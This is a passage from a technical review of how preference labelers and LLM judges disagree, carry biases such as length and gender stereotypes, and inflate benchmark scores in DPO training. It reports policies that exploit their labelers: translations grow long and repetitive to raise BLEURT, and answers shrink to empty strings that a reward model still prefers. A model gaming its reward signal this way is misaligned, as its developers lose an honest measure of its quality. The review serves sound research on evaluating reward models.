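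GPT-4 originally rated the UltraFeedback answers, while people rated those in HelpSteer2, another of the four datasets. FsfairX disagreed with the GPT-4 and human labels at similar rates.

FsfairX was trained partly on UltraFeedback, which probably raises its agreement with that dataset. But ties in UltraFeedback lower agreement. When GPT-4 gave both answers in a pair the same score, their order is arbitrary, and any labeler would match it only half the time. If a tenth of the pairs were tied, even a perfect copy of GPT-4's judgment would agree with only 95% of the labels.

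When FsfairX disagrees with a dataset's label, either could be wrong, but Djuhera and colleagues treat the contested pairs as errors in the datasets. They tested this on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with human labels, by training two models with DPO on all the pairs and then on only those where FsfairX agreed with the human labels. Dropping the contested pairs raised the scores on two benchmark suites by 0.3 to 0.5 points. Keeping only the pairs with a large gap in FsfairX's scores lowered the benchmark scores by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The contested pairs were probably less useful than the rest, but the gain from dropping them is small enough to be chance.

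They also scored two of the datasets with a Skywork reward model and found that the gaps between chosen and rejected answers were distributed much as they were for FsfairX. This doesn't show how often the two models agree, because two reward models can each score the rejected answer higher in a quarter of the pairs without doing so in the same pairs.

### Judges against judges

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement. Four language models answered 100 questions about criminal law, using retrieved passages that sometimes lacked the necessary evidence. A judge, GPT-OSS-120B, rated each of the 2,400 answers, and a fixed rule turned the ratings into preference pairs. The rule compares answers first on whether they attempt or decline the question, then on whether the passages support them, then on correctness,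 and finally on completeness. Three more judges rated the same answers.

| What the judges rated | Chance | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts or declines the question | 50.1% | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| Supported by the passages | 74.7% | 84.3% | 0.379 |
| Correct | 74.7% | 94.2% | 0.771 |
| Complete | 69.4% | 91.5% | 0.722 |

When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the pairs from the other judges' ratings, the preferred answer stayed the same in 91.7% of the 1,220 original pairs and switched in 1.2%. The remaining 7% must have become ties.

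Most of those pairs were easy to judge, however, because in 957 of them one answer attempted the question and the other declined it. Of these, 99.8% kept the same order. The order of the other 263 pairs depended on support, correctness or completeness, and the published totals imply that only about 164 of them, or 62%, kept the same order. Nearly all the rest became ties. The rule had also discarded 2,380 of the 3,600 possible pairs because GPT-OSS-120B rated both answers equally, and another judge might have preferred one answer in some of those.

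The low reversal rate means that if a developer discards ties, changing the judge in this setting would mostly add and remove pairs rather than reverse them. Labelers that give continuous scores rarely tie, so the same uncertainty would appear as reversals.

Agreement among judges varies just as widely in other studies. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), nine language models made yes-or-no judgments about whether an answer about software design met a specific criterion. On average, any two of them agreed on 94.1% of the decisions, with a kappa of 0.836, which implies that chance agreement would be about 64%. All nine agreed on 85.8%. Two human reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6% of a smaller set. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), judges rated how well AI agents used software tools. Kappas among six general models ranged from about 0.2 (fair agreement) to above 0.6 (substantial agreement), and disagreement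 was concentrated on the middle rating, for partly correct work. Prometheus-2, a model trained specifically for judging, gave the same rating as the others only 42 to 52% of the time, with kappas between 0.01 and 0.07, which is little better than chance.

### PairRM, ArmoRM, Skywork and GPT-4o

No published study appears to compare these four labelers pair by pair on the same answers, but their accuracies on a shared test limit how often they can disagree. If two labelers never tie and are right on shares $a$ and $b$ of the same pairs, they disagree on at least $|a-b|$ of the pairs and at most $(1-a)+(1-b)$.

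*RMB* (2024), a test for reward models, reports the accuracy of three of the labelers on twelve categories of harmful requests. The next table shows the two limits, calculated for each category and then averaged. The last column is calculated as if one labeler's mistakes were unrelated to the other's.

| Labelers | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement | With unrelated mistakes |
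|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM and Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 53% | 89% | 64% |
| ArmoRM and GPT-4o | 59% | 83% | 66% |
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) and GPT-4o | 70% | 94% | 75% |

ArmoRM and GPT-4o therefore disagree on at least a sixth of these pairs on average, and on at least 30% in the worst category. Labelers usually find the same pairs difficult, so the true rates are probably higher than those in the last column.

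These limits apply only to the answers in the test. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared the same labelers with human rankings of Chinese answers, leaving out ties. On prompts from public datasets, ArmoRM was right on 71.5% of pairs and GPT-4o on 64.0%. On instructions from real users, ArmoRM was right on 67.7% and GPT-4o on 72.7%. These gaps mean the two labelers must disagree on at least 7.5% of the first set of pairs and 5% of the second, and with accuracies this low the true figures are probably much higher.

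For PairRM, the only available comparison is of overall win rates. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) compares eight sets of machine-written summaries with 256 human-written ones, and finds that PairRM and GPT-4 give similar win rates and mostly rank the sets in the same order. But similar win rates don't show how often two labelers agree on individual pairs. If each prefers the machine's summary 60% of the time, they may agree on every pair or on as few as 20%.

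Averaging also explains why judges can agree so closely about which model is best. Each model's score averages many answers, so mistakes on single answers largely cancel. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of legal writing, any two of the four judges ordered about 96% of the pairs of models the same way. The label on a preference pair is not averaged over many answers, so agreement on a leaderboard is weak evidence of agreement on training labels.

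### Why close answers produce disagreement

An idealised model helps to explain the spread in these rates. Suppose two labelers' scores for answers to the same prompt are jointly normal with correlation $r$. The probability that they put two randomly drawn answers in the same order is

$$P(\text{agree}) = 1 - \frac{\arccos r}{\pi}.$$

| Correlation between scores | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
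| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.82 | 81% |
| 0.9 | 86% |
| 0.95 | 90% |

Agreement falls quickly as the correlation between two labelers' scores drops below 1. In this model, the 70 to 80% agreement that Djuhera and colleagues found corresponds to correlations between 0.59 and 0.81. GPT-4o's 80.5% agreement with the model-size rule is at the top of the same range, although that rule gives no scores, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to it.

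The correlation depends on the answers as well as the two labelers. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an error with a standard deviation of 1, and the two labelers' errors are independent. If true quality has a standard deviation of $s$ among the answers, the correlation is $r = s^2/(s^2+1)$.

| Spread of true quality, $s$ | Correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 80% |
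| 1 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 56% |

The labelers are equally careful in all three rows. They agree less in the second and third rows because the answers are closer in quality, while the labelers' errors are just as large. Answers from a mixed pool of strong and weak models resemble the first row, and several answers from one policy are closer to the other two.

Measurements against human ratings fit this account. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared the averages with scores from six reward models and four judges. The correlations were markedly lower among answers that people considered similarly good, and also among answers on which people disagreed. The first drop is partly arithmetic,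 because removing the very good and very bad answers lowers a correlation even if the labeler's errors stay the same. The study compares labelers only with people, but two labelers that both track quality less well will also agree with each other less, unless they make the same mistakes.

Agreeing on the best of many answers is harder than agreeing on the better of two. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares reward models trained on the same preference data but built on base models pretrained with different random seeds. When two of them each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, on both summarization and general helpfulness and at every model size tested. They still agreed far more often than random picks, which would match one time in 16. But retraining a reward model from scratch, including pretraining, would have changed most of the chosen answers.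 Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often.

In data like SimPO's, each pair consists of the best and worst of five answers, so two labelers produce the same pair only if they agree on both. By chance, that happens 5% of the time. Identical pairs will therefore be less common than an ordinary agreement rate suggests.

In *Helping or Herding?*, disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning as the policy moved towards answers that its own reward model scored highly. An agreement rate measured on the starting policy's answers can therefore overstate agreement later in training.

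Researchers can also look for disagreement on purpose. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) compares reward models on the pairs of answers they disagree about most, and uses a reference labeler to decide which answer is better. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Gemma 2 matched the reference on 91.6% of its pairs, ArmoRM on 48.3%, and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model on 24.9%. When two labelers disagree, exactly one of them matches the reference, so a high score for one means a low score for another. A reward model that scores below 50% on this test is therefore not necessarily worse than guessing on ordinary pairs. The Skywork models were at both ends of the ranking, which is a reason not to treat them as a single labeler.

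### Random and systematic disagreement

What a given amount of disagreement does to the policy depends on whether it follows a pattern. Random flips shorten DPO's first update but leave its direction alone. If $g$ is the average gradient with the original labels and a second labeler flips a random share $e$ of them, the expected gradient becomes

$$(1-e)\,g - e\,g = (1-2e)\,g.$$

Randomly flipping 20% of the preference labels leaves 60% of the average gradient, and flipping 30% leaves 40%. The sampling noise doesn't shrink with the gradient, so keeping the same signal-to-noise ratio takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs, where $e$ is the fraction of labels flipped. That is 2.8 times as many pairs at 20% and 6.3 times at 30%. These figures usually overstate how many extra pairs are needed, because real labelers disagree mostly about answers that are close in quality.

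Random labeling mistakes may weaken training gradually. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a result consistent with this for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels. As the share of randomly flipped labels rose across five levels, the model's accuracy in ranking test pairs fell from 66.2% to 58.8%.

Suppose the flips depend on length. In 50 of 100 pairs, the better answer is the longer one. A perfect labeler chooses 50 longer and 50 shorter answers, so its labels don't favor longer answers overall. One imperfect labeler flips the labels on 20 pairs at random. Another also flips 20, but only in pairs where the better answer is shorter.

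| Labeler | Agreement with the perfect labeler | Better minus worse answers chosen | Longer minus shorter answers chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| Random flips | 80% | 60 | 0 |
| Flips towards length | 80% | 60 | 40 |

The two imperfect labelers have the same agreement rate and accuracy, but only one trains the policy to write longer answers. A labeler that favours lists or refusals would similarly train the policy to produce more of them. Agreement rates don't reveal such biases, so a developer would have to check whether one labeler's choices in the disputed pairs are consistently longer, more cautious or more heavily formatted.

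Some evidence suggests that real disagreement is partly systematic. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compares 19 judges on which answer they prefer and how they judge the answers' attributes. When two judges chose opposite winners, they still agreed on 82 to 90% of attribute judgments, depending on the dataset. That figure covers only the minority of attribute judgments that were stable for both judges. In those cases, the judges seem to have identified the same attributes but weighted them differently, a difference that would recur across pairs of answers.

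Nadaf found a possible example in two reward models with almost the same accuracy on a set of diagnostic pairs (93.5% for a Skywork model and 94.2% for ArmoRM). Skywork gave lower scores to answers with a more confident tone or more formatting, while ArmoRM gave them higher scores. The tests of tone and formatting used only two pairs each, so the results are only enough to justify a larger test.

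The idealised model also suggests why labelers that disagree fairly often can produce similar policies. If a labeler ranks five answers and its scores have a correlation of $r$ with true quality, the chosen and rejected answers differ in quality by an average of about $2.33r$ standard deviations. (The 2.33 is the average distance between the highest and lowest of five draws from a normal distribution. Note that $r$ now relates a labeler to true quality and not to another labeler.)

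Disagreement between labelers can rise noticeably with only a modest loss in the quality of the training pairs. For example, if two labelers make independent errors and each has a correlation of 0.9 with quality, their correlation with each other is $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and they agree on 80% of pairs. If each labeler's correlation with quality is 0.77 instead, they agree on only 70%, but the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers falls only from 2.1 to 1.8 standard deviations, or about 14%.

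Sampling more answers can also make up for a weak labeler. A perfect labeler gets an average gap of 1.13 standard deviations from two answers per prompt, and a labeler with a correlation of 0.5 gets about the same gap from five. All of these figures are illustrations that assume normal distributions and independent errors, but two labelers that share a bias can agree often while both are wrong.

### Differences in social bias

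Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) give the most detailed evidence of a systematic difference in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. They tested 27 models, including five in depth, which they chose because those models score well on RewardBench or are widely used. One test, WinoGender, has 240 pairs of sentences about people in various occupations. The sentences in each pair differ only in whether the pronoun is male or female. Neither sentence is the correct answer, so a labeler without a gender preference should choose the male and female versions about equally often.

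| Reward model | Share of pairs in which it scored the female version higher |
|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B | 27% |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 47% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 51% |
| InternLM2, 7B | 60% |
| Eurus, 7B | 65% |

The results for INF-ORM and ArmoRM do not differ significantly from an even split, but those for the other three models do. Skywork and Eurus lean in opposite directions and must disagree on at least 38% of the pairs. Because these models were trained on partly overlapping data, Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that the direction of the bias depends more on the individual training run than on preference data in general.

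The biases were more alike on a second test, StereoSet, which offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a short text. On gender, all five reward models preferred the stereotype more often, including ArmoRM, which did so in 67% of pairs despite its balanced result on WinoGender. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the wider group, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the opposite. Replacing one of these labelers with another may therefore leave the bias in place, and a high agreement rate between them would not reveal it.

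Overall averages can also hide such patterns. Skywork chose the stereotype in 51% of all StereoSet pairs, which looks neutral, but the rate was 64% for pairs about gender, 58% for professions, 43% for race and 40% for religion.

Across 24 models, a higher RewardBench score went with less stereotyping about race and religion (rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.52), but had no relation to the size of the gender bias on WinoGender. A developer who picks the top-ranked labeler might therefore not get one with less gender bias. Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't train any policies, so we don't know how much of a labeler's bias a policy would acquire. Pairs that differ only in a pronoun are also rare in ordinary training data, where larger differences between the answers would often outweigh a small preference for one pronoun.

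### When one labeler gives two verdicts

The same labeler can also change its verdict when the prompt is reworded. Ghazaryan and Dönmez repeated the WinoGender test with an explicit instruction to complete the sentence, and 9 to 32% of each reward model's choices changed. The share of pairs in which Skywork chose the female version rose from 27 to 39%. On another part of StereoSet, InternLM2 had ranked an irrelevant sentence above a coherent but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, and the new wording reduced this to 13%. The highest rate of changed choices, 32%, is about the same as the rate at which FsfairX reversed verdicts in the public datasets. These pairs were unusually close, though, so the effect on ordinary answers is probably smaller.

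Judges that compare two answers, such as PairRM, can also change their verdict when the order of the answers changes. A common remedy, used in *From Feelings to Metrics*, is to ask the judge twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and combine the verdicts. If the verdicts contradict each other, a developer can record a tie or, like Xu and colleagues, drop the pair.

Pairwise verdicts can also contradict one another. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o compare every pair among five or so answers to a prompt, in random order. Some of the verdicts formed cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which leaves no best answer among the three. They used a reward model trained on human labels to remove enough of GPT-4o's verdicts to leave a consistent ranking. A reward model that scores each answer separately can't produce cycles, because scores can always be put in order, but that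 order can still be wrong.

The same ratings can produce different labels depending on how a developer combines them. Suppose a judge rates one answer 5 for helpfulness, 5 for instruction-following, 3 for honesty and 2 for truthfulness, and rates a second answer 4 on all four. The second answer wins if the developer compares means, 4 against 3.75, but the first wins if only helpfulness counts. A judge asked for one overall score might prefer either.

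In UltraFeedback, GPT-4's overall scores and its separate ratings didn't always favour the same answer. In 2023 Argilla, a company that makes software for labeling data, noticed that GPT-4 had given some answers the highest overall score but a very negative written critique. Argilla rebuilt the preference pairs from the mean of the separate ratings. The two versions of the dataset have the same prompts, answers and judge, but they don't always mark the same answer as chosen. The 0.7-point gain that Ivison and colleagues found on UltraFeedback came from the same kind of change.

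## Whether the gains are better answers or agreement with the benchmark's judge

The largest differences between labelers come from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a policy could score well because its labeler and the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, share a bias. The argument runs like this:

1. The labeler favours some features, such as length, headings or a confident tone, by more than they add to the quality of an answer.
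2. Training on its labels makes those features more common in the policy's answers.
3. The benchmark's judge favours the same features.
4. The policy's score therefore rises even when its answers are no more correct or useful.

Geng and colleagues' results support the first two steps, since GPT-4o's labels taught their policy to write longer answers. The third is plausible because developers often use related models for labeling and judging. GPT-4, for example, rated the answers in UltraFeedback. But the argument doesn't establish how large the effect is. All four steps could be true and explain only one point of a nine-point gain. Labelers and judges may also share a preference for correct answers, which is what developers want.

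The two explanations predict different results:

| Test | If the gains are mostly shared bias | If the answers are mostly better |
|---|---|---|
| Votes by people | Much smaller gains, perhaps a different order of labelers | Similar gains, similar order |
| A judge unrelated to the labeler | The gain shrinks | The gain stays |
| Tests with answer keys | Flat or falling scores | Rising scores, at least on tasks that the training covers |

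Benchmarks with answer keys are the least decisive of these tests, because a clearer explanation doesn't raise a multiple-choice score. AlpacaEval 2 could therefore have moved more than other benchmarks in the Tülu 3 and size-rule experiments either because the answers got better or because they agreed more with the judge. In Shang and colleagues' results, Skywork labelers ranked higher when another Skywork model did the grading, which fits the prediction that related judges share biases.

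### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

People's votes are the most direct test, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used them to compare nine reward models. Frick and colleagues took 8,000 prompts, most of them from Chatbot Arena users, and sampled 16 answers to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored all the answers. Its highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the answer at a randomly drawn rank, the same for every reward model, became the rejected one. They then used DPO to train one copy of the Llama model for each reward model, with identical settings, which avoids the retuning that complicates the SimPO comparison.

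For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine policies with one another and with three unmodified Llama models. They saw the models' names only after voting. They cast 12,190 votes, and each model appeared in about 2,000 of them.

| Labeler | Arena score | 95% interval | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene, 70B | 1216 | 1206 to 1226 | 1209 |
| Athene, 8B | 1209 | 1199 to 1219 | 1203 |
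| InternLM2, 7B | 1204 | 1194 to 1212 | 1201 |
| OffsetBias, 8B | 1200 | 1191 to 1209 | 1197 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 1189 | 1181 to 1198 | 1185 |
| None (starting model) | 1178 | 1168 to 1187 | 1177 |
| Skywork, 8B | 1176 | 1166 to 1185 | 1171 |
| Skywork, 27B | 1173 | 1163 to 1182 | 1170 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 1173 | 1163 to 1182 | 1170 |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 1172 | 1163 to 1180 | 1170 |

Only differences between arena scores are meaningful. The best policy scores 38 points higher than the starting model, which corresponds to winning about 55% of their direct comparisons, excluding ties. The gap between the best and worst labelers is 44 points. If all nine labelers were equally good, sampling error in the votes would produce a gap of about 14 points on average.

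People can therefore tell apart policies trained with different labelers, and a bias shared by two language models can't fully explain labeler effects. A well-regarded labeler also doesn't guarantee improvement. In the vote, the policies trained with four of the nine labelers did no better than the starting model, and ArmoRM's 11-point gain is not clearly larger than chance. However, each labeler had only one training run, and the intervals don't include the variation between runs.

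The sizes of the gains in the vote are harder to reconcile with those on AlpacaEval 2. The unmodified 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 can serve as a rough yardstick. It scored 1228 in the vote, 50 points above the 8-billion-parameter model, so training on labels from the best labeler closed about three quarters of that gap, and training on ArmoRM's labels closed about a fifth. On AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues list the older Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 34.4, 8.4 points above its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. DPO with ArmoRM's labels raised the smaller model by 22.2 points, more than two and a half times that gap.

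The two experiments used different versions of Llama, very different numbers of prompts and different rules for picking the rejected answer, which may explain part of the contrast. But the contrast is large enough to suggest that AlpacaEval 2 exaggerates how much this kind of training improves answers for users. Running AlpacaEval 2 on the same nine policies would be a cleaner check, but Frick and colleagues don't report those scores.

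The policy trained with ArmoRM finished 16 points above the one trained with the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, but in the earlier checklist paper, a Skywork model of that size beat ArmoRM on both chat benchmarks. The order may have reversed because human and model judges disagree about these labelers. It may also have reversed because the checklist paper's policy was a Qwen model, if the best labeler depends on the policy being trained.

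RewardBench scores did not help predict the vote, and Frick and colleagues found that they correlated negatively with arena scores. The team had picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench, which narrows the range of scores to compare, and a negative correlation among nine models could be chance. Still, labels from the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, which once had the highest RewardBench score, gave no measurable gain here.

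Frick and colleagues built their own test from earlier Chatbot Arena votes and questions with known answers. It predicted the arena scores much better, with a correlation of 0.77. With nine policies, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many candidate measures against the same nine policies, so the best one's correlation is probably partly due to luck. Several of the researchers, including Frick, had also worked on Athene, but the voting was blind, so this is unlikely to have affected the result.

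### An independent check on SimPO

Meng and colleagues also submitted a model to Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. They trained Google's Gemma-2-9B-it with SimPO on ArmoRM's labels, which raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 51.1% to 72.4%. They looked only at automated metrics during development. The model rose from 36th to 25th place on the Arena leaderboard, and by mid-September 2024 it was the highest-ranked model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. People would have had no particular reason to like its answers if the training had merely exploited GPT-4 Turbo's biases. The model also kept its scores in mathematics and general knowledge, which the Llama version had partly lost at a high learning rate.

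The improvement was therefore real for users, but AlpacaEval 2 again seems to overstate it. The trained Gemma model scored 17 points higher than a version of GPT-4 Turbo on that benchmark and ranked first on Meng and colleagues' list of top models, but it ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena. The two leaderboards include different models, so the ranks aren't strictly comparable, but that alone can't easily explain the gap.

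This result is weak evidence about the choice of labeler. Meng and colleagues submitted only their best model, so the votes measure the combined effect of SimPO, ArmoRM and newly sampled answers, relative to no further training. Votes on a Gemma model trained on PairRM's labels would have shown how much ArmoRM contributed.

### What a vote measures

Human votes don't depend on a language model's preferences, so they are good evidence that the gains aren't just agreement between the labeler and the judge. They are weaker evidence that the answers are more accurate. In the test of nine reward models, voters had no answer key, and the median voter cast one vote.

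People reward style too. In Frick and colleagues' collection of 16,038 earlier comparisons, a rule that always picks the longer answer did better than guessing, matching 59.8% of people's votes, excluding ties. The reward model ArmoRM matched 60.6%, and three of the nine reward models did slightly worse than the length rule. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so preferring them isn't necessarily a mistake.

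To try to remove this effect, Frick and colleagues applied style control, refitting the arena scores with answer length and Markdown formatting as additional variables. This estimates how the policies would compare if their answers were similar in length and formatting. The best policy's lead over the starting model fell from 38 to 32 points, and the gap between the best and worst labelers fell from 44 to 39. The order hardly changed. Length and formatting therefore explain only a small part of the differences.

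Nemotron's result fits this. When people had preferred the shorter of two answers, Nemotron agreed with them 62.7% of the time, more often than any other reward model or judge in the test. The policy trained with it remained among the lowest-scoring after style control, so it probably didn't lose votes just by being too brief.

The correction doesn't adjust for tone, confidence or the appearance of expertise. Meng and colleagues give an example in which a user asks what language people speak in Argentina. A Llama model trained with SimPO names the local dialect and adds a numbered list of its features. They describe this answer as more detailed and better formatted than GPT-4 Turbo's. But the list has "c" and "z" pronounced as "sh", when speakers of that dialect pronounce "ll" and "y" that way. A voter who doesn't know the dialect would probably miss the mistake and might well prefer the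 list.

### What judges reward

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined which features of an answer lead a model judge to prefer it. They changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge gave an overall verdict and also rated each answer on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness. They then compared the ratings across models, using four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

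| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The high correlation for style is difficult to interpret. The same judge rated style and gave the overall verdict, so a good general impression could have raised both. The correlation for correctness is also high, as one would expect if better models tend to be better at everything.

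A second experiment is more informative because Feuer and colleagues changed the answers directly. They made the same kind of change to every answer from their top-scoring policy, then had GPT-4o mini judge the answers again. Inserting an error into an important fact lowered the Arena-Hard score by 13%. Making the answers as short as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

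However, the sarcasm was easier to notice than the factual error, because it ran through the whole answer while the error changed only one claim. Compression may also have removed useful explanation, although the instructions were to keep every factual claim. There was no human comparison either, and people would probably dislike sarcastic answers too. The experiment does show that a policy can make serious factual mistakes and keep most of its Arena-Hard score.

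Feuer and colleagues also measured how DPO on UltraFeedback changed three Llama-3-8B models that had earlier been fine-tuned in different ways. They averaged scores across existing tests with answer keys in each of three areas.

| Earlier fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
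| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The changes in instruction-following are all within each score's margin of error of about 3.5 points. World knowledge fell slightly in all three models, while the Arena-Hard score rose by half in one and more than doubled in the other two. GPT-4 models supplied both the training labels and the benchmark verdicts, and a bias shared by the two would produce roughly this pattern. Better writing could produce much the same pattern, though, since nobody expects preference pairs to teach a model many new facts. The Magpie model's 5-point gain in safety is also a real improvement that doesn't depend on Arena-Hard's judge.

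Across eight models, Feuer and colleagues found that Arena-Hard correlated more strongly with Chatbot Arena (0.81) than with HELM (0.40), a large collection of tests with answer keys. Eight models are too few to establish the difference, but the result suggests that people and model judges share some preferences. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

### Preference leakage

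A judge may also have biases specific to its own family of models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour *students*, meaning models trained on data from the judge or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and fine-tuned a separate student on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, with the original models as judges.

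Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate of model $i$'s student when model $j$ is the judge, and let $\bar W_i = (W_{ii} + W_{ij})/2$ be that student's average over the two judges. The leakage score for the pair is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right).$$

Suppose each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. Each student then averages 50% across the two judges, and the score is 20%. A score of zero means changing the judge makes no difference on average.

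With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Students built on Qwen2.5-14B showed a similar pattern. These students learned by imitating whole answers rather than from preference labels, but Li and colleagues also tested labels. They fine-tuned Mistral on human-written data, sampled two answers to each prompt, and trained one copy with DPO on GPT-4o's labels and another on Gemini's.

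| What the student received from its teacher | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, for fine-tuning | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Labels, for DPO | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| A few example answers in the prompt, no training | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

If the two students are equally good, a score of 5.2% means that each wins 52.6% of comparisons when its own labeler judges and 47.4% when the other labeler does. The negative scores in the last row are presumably noise, so the DPO result isn't far from what chance could produce. The DPO test is also an extreme case, because the labeler and the judge are the same model. In most experiments with GPT-4 labels, they are different but related models. When Li and colleagues judged the fine-tuned students with other models from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-4o, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9%. With judges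 from older series, it fell to 2.8%. They didn't repeat this for DPO.

This suggests that a labeler's favouritism towards its own students adds little to the gains from preference training. But the score only measures how two judges differ. If GPT-4o and Llama equally overvalue long, neatly formatted answers, changing the judge has no effect and the score is zero. DPO's near-zero score could therefore mean that neither judge is biased, or that they share the same biases, possibly ones common to most language models.

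Much of the leakage that does occur seems to come from style. When Li and colleagues had another model remove the answers' characteristic style or formatting without changing their meaning, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to between 9 and 10%. The judges identified their own students' answers about as well as guessing would, so they weren't deliberately favouring them. But a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain recognizable traces of the teacher.

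Human verdicts provide a check that doesn't depend on a second judge. Li and colleagues collected comparisons in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4-related data, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 wrongly chose that model's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected it. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points. These models also learned by imitation, so the figure probably overstates the problem for DPO.

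### When the labeler grades its own policy

A benchmark can mislead most when its judge also labeled the training data. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* includes an example from Chinese-to-English translation. The experimenters sampled 32 translations of each sentence and used BLEURT, an automatic quality metric, to pick the best and worst for DPO. BLEURT was also their main evaluation metric, but they reported COMET and BLEU too. The table shows two of their runs, with different values of $\beta$.

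| Policy | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 61.6 | 77.9 | 17.6 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 67.7 | 70.2 | 7.2 |
| DPO, $\beta = 1.2$ | 67.1 | 81.3 | 22.4 |

The first DPO run is slightly better by BLEURT alone, but its policy had learned to write repetitive translations about three times as long as the reference translations. The second run improved on all three metrics. A gain on the labeler's own metric can therefore be real or spurious, and an independent measure is needed to tell which.

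*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in chat models. The study used online DPO with a range of labelers: a weak reward model built on DeBERTa, a strong Skywork-Reward-V2 model, a safety reward model called Beaver, and several versions of GPT-5. The labeler in each experiment also judged the trained policy's answers against those of the starting model, so no policy has a win rate from any other judge. The independent check is the average accuracy on seven benchmarks with answer keys.

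For Qwen3-1.7B, trained on prompts about harmlessness with randomly selected pairs, the results were as follows:

| Labeler and judge | Win rate over the starting model | Change in benchmark accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 97.9% | −5.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.1% | +0.5 |
| Skywork | 60.9% | +1.2 |
| Beaver | 60.2% | 0.0 |

Anyone choosing a labeler by these win rates would pick DeBERTa, whose policy lost the most accuracy. The win rates can't be compared with one another because each comes from a different judge. Skywork might rate the GPT-5 policy higher than its own, but the experiment doesn't include that comparison.

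Some of the failures were much worse and would have been obvious to any reader. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, answers shrank from an average of 206 characters until, by step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty. Beaver still scored them higher than the starting model's answers more than 70% of the time. A Llama model trained on DeBERTa's labels answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election.

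A high win rate from the policy's own labeler doesn't always hide damage, though. On helpfulness prompts, policies trained on DeBERTa's labels won 89 to 96% of comparisons, and their accuracy rose by 0.8 to 2.2 points. With Skywork, the strong reward model, average accuracy fell by about 10 points on UltraFeedback prompts and varied widely between runs. Skywork's average win rates there were only 43 to 53%, so they gave at least some warning of the damage.

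Oh and colleagues mainly tested whether choosing pairs by the policy's uncertainty works better than choosing them at random. Their answer doesn't depend much on the evaluator. With GPT-5 models as labeler and judge, random selection had the higher win rate in all six comparisons. With reward models, the results were mixed, and uncertainty-based selection had no consistent advantage. It also took about 20 times as long, but it prevented some of the worst collapses, especially in Gemma-2B.

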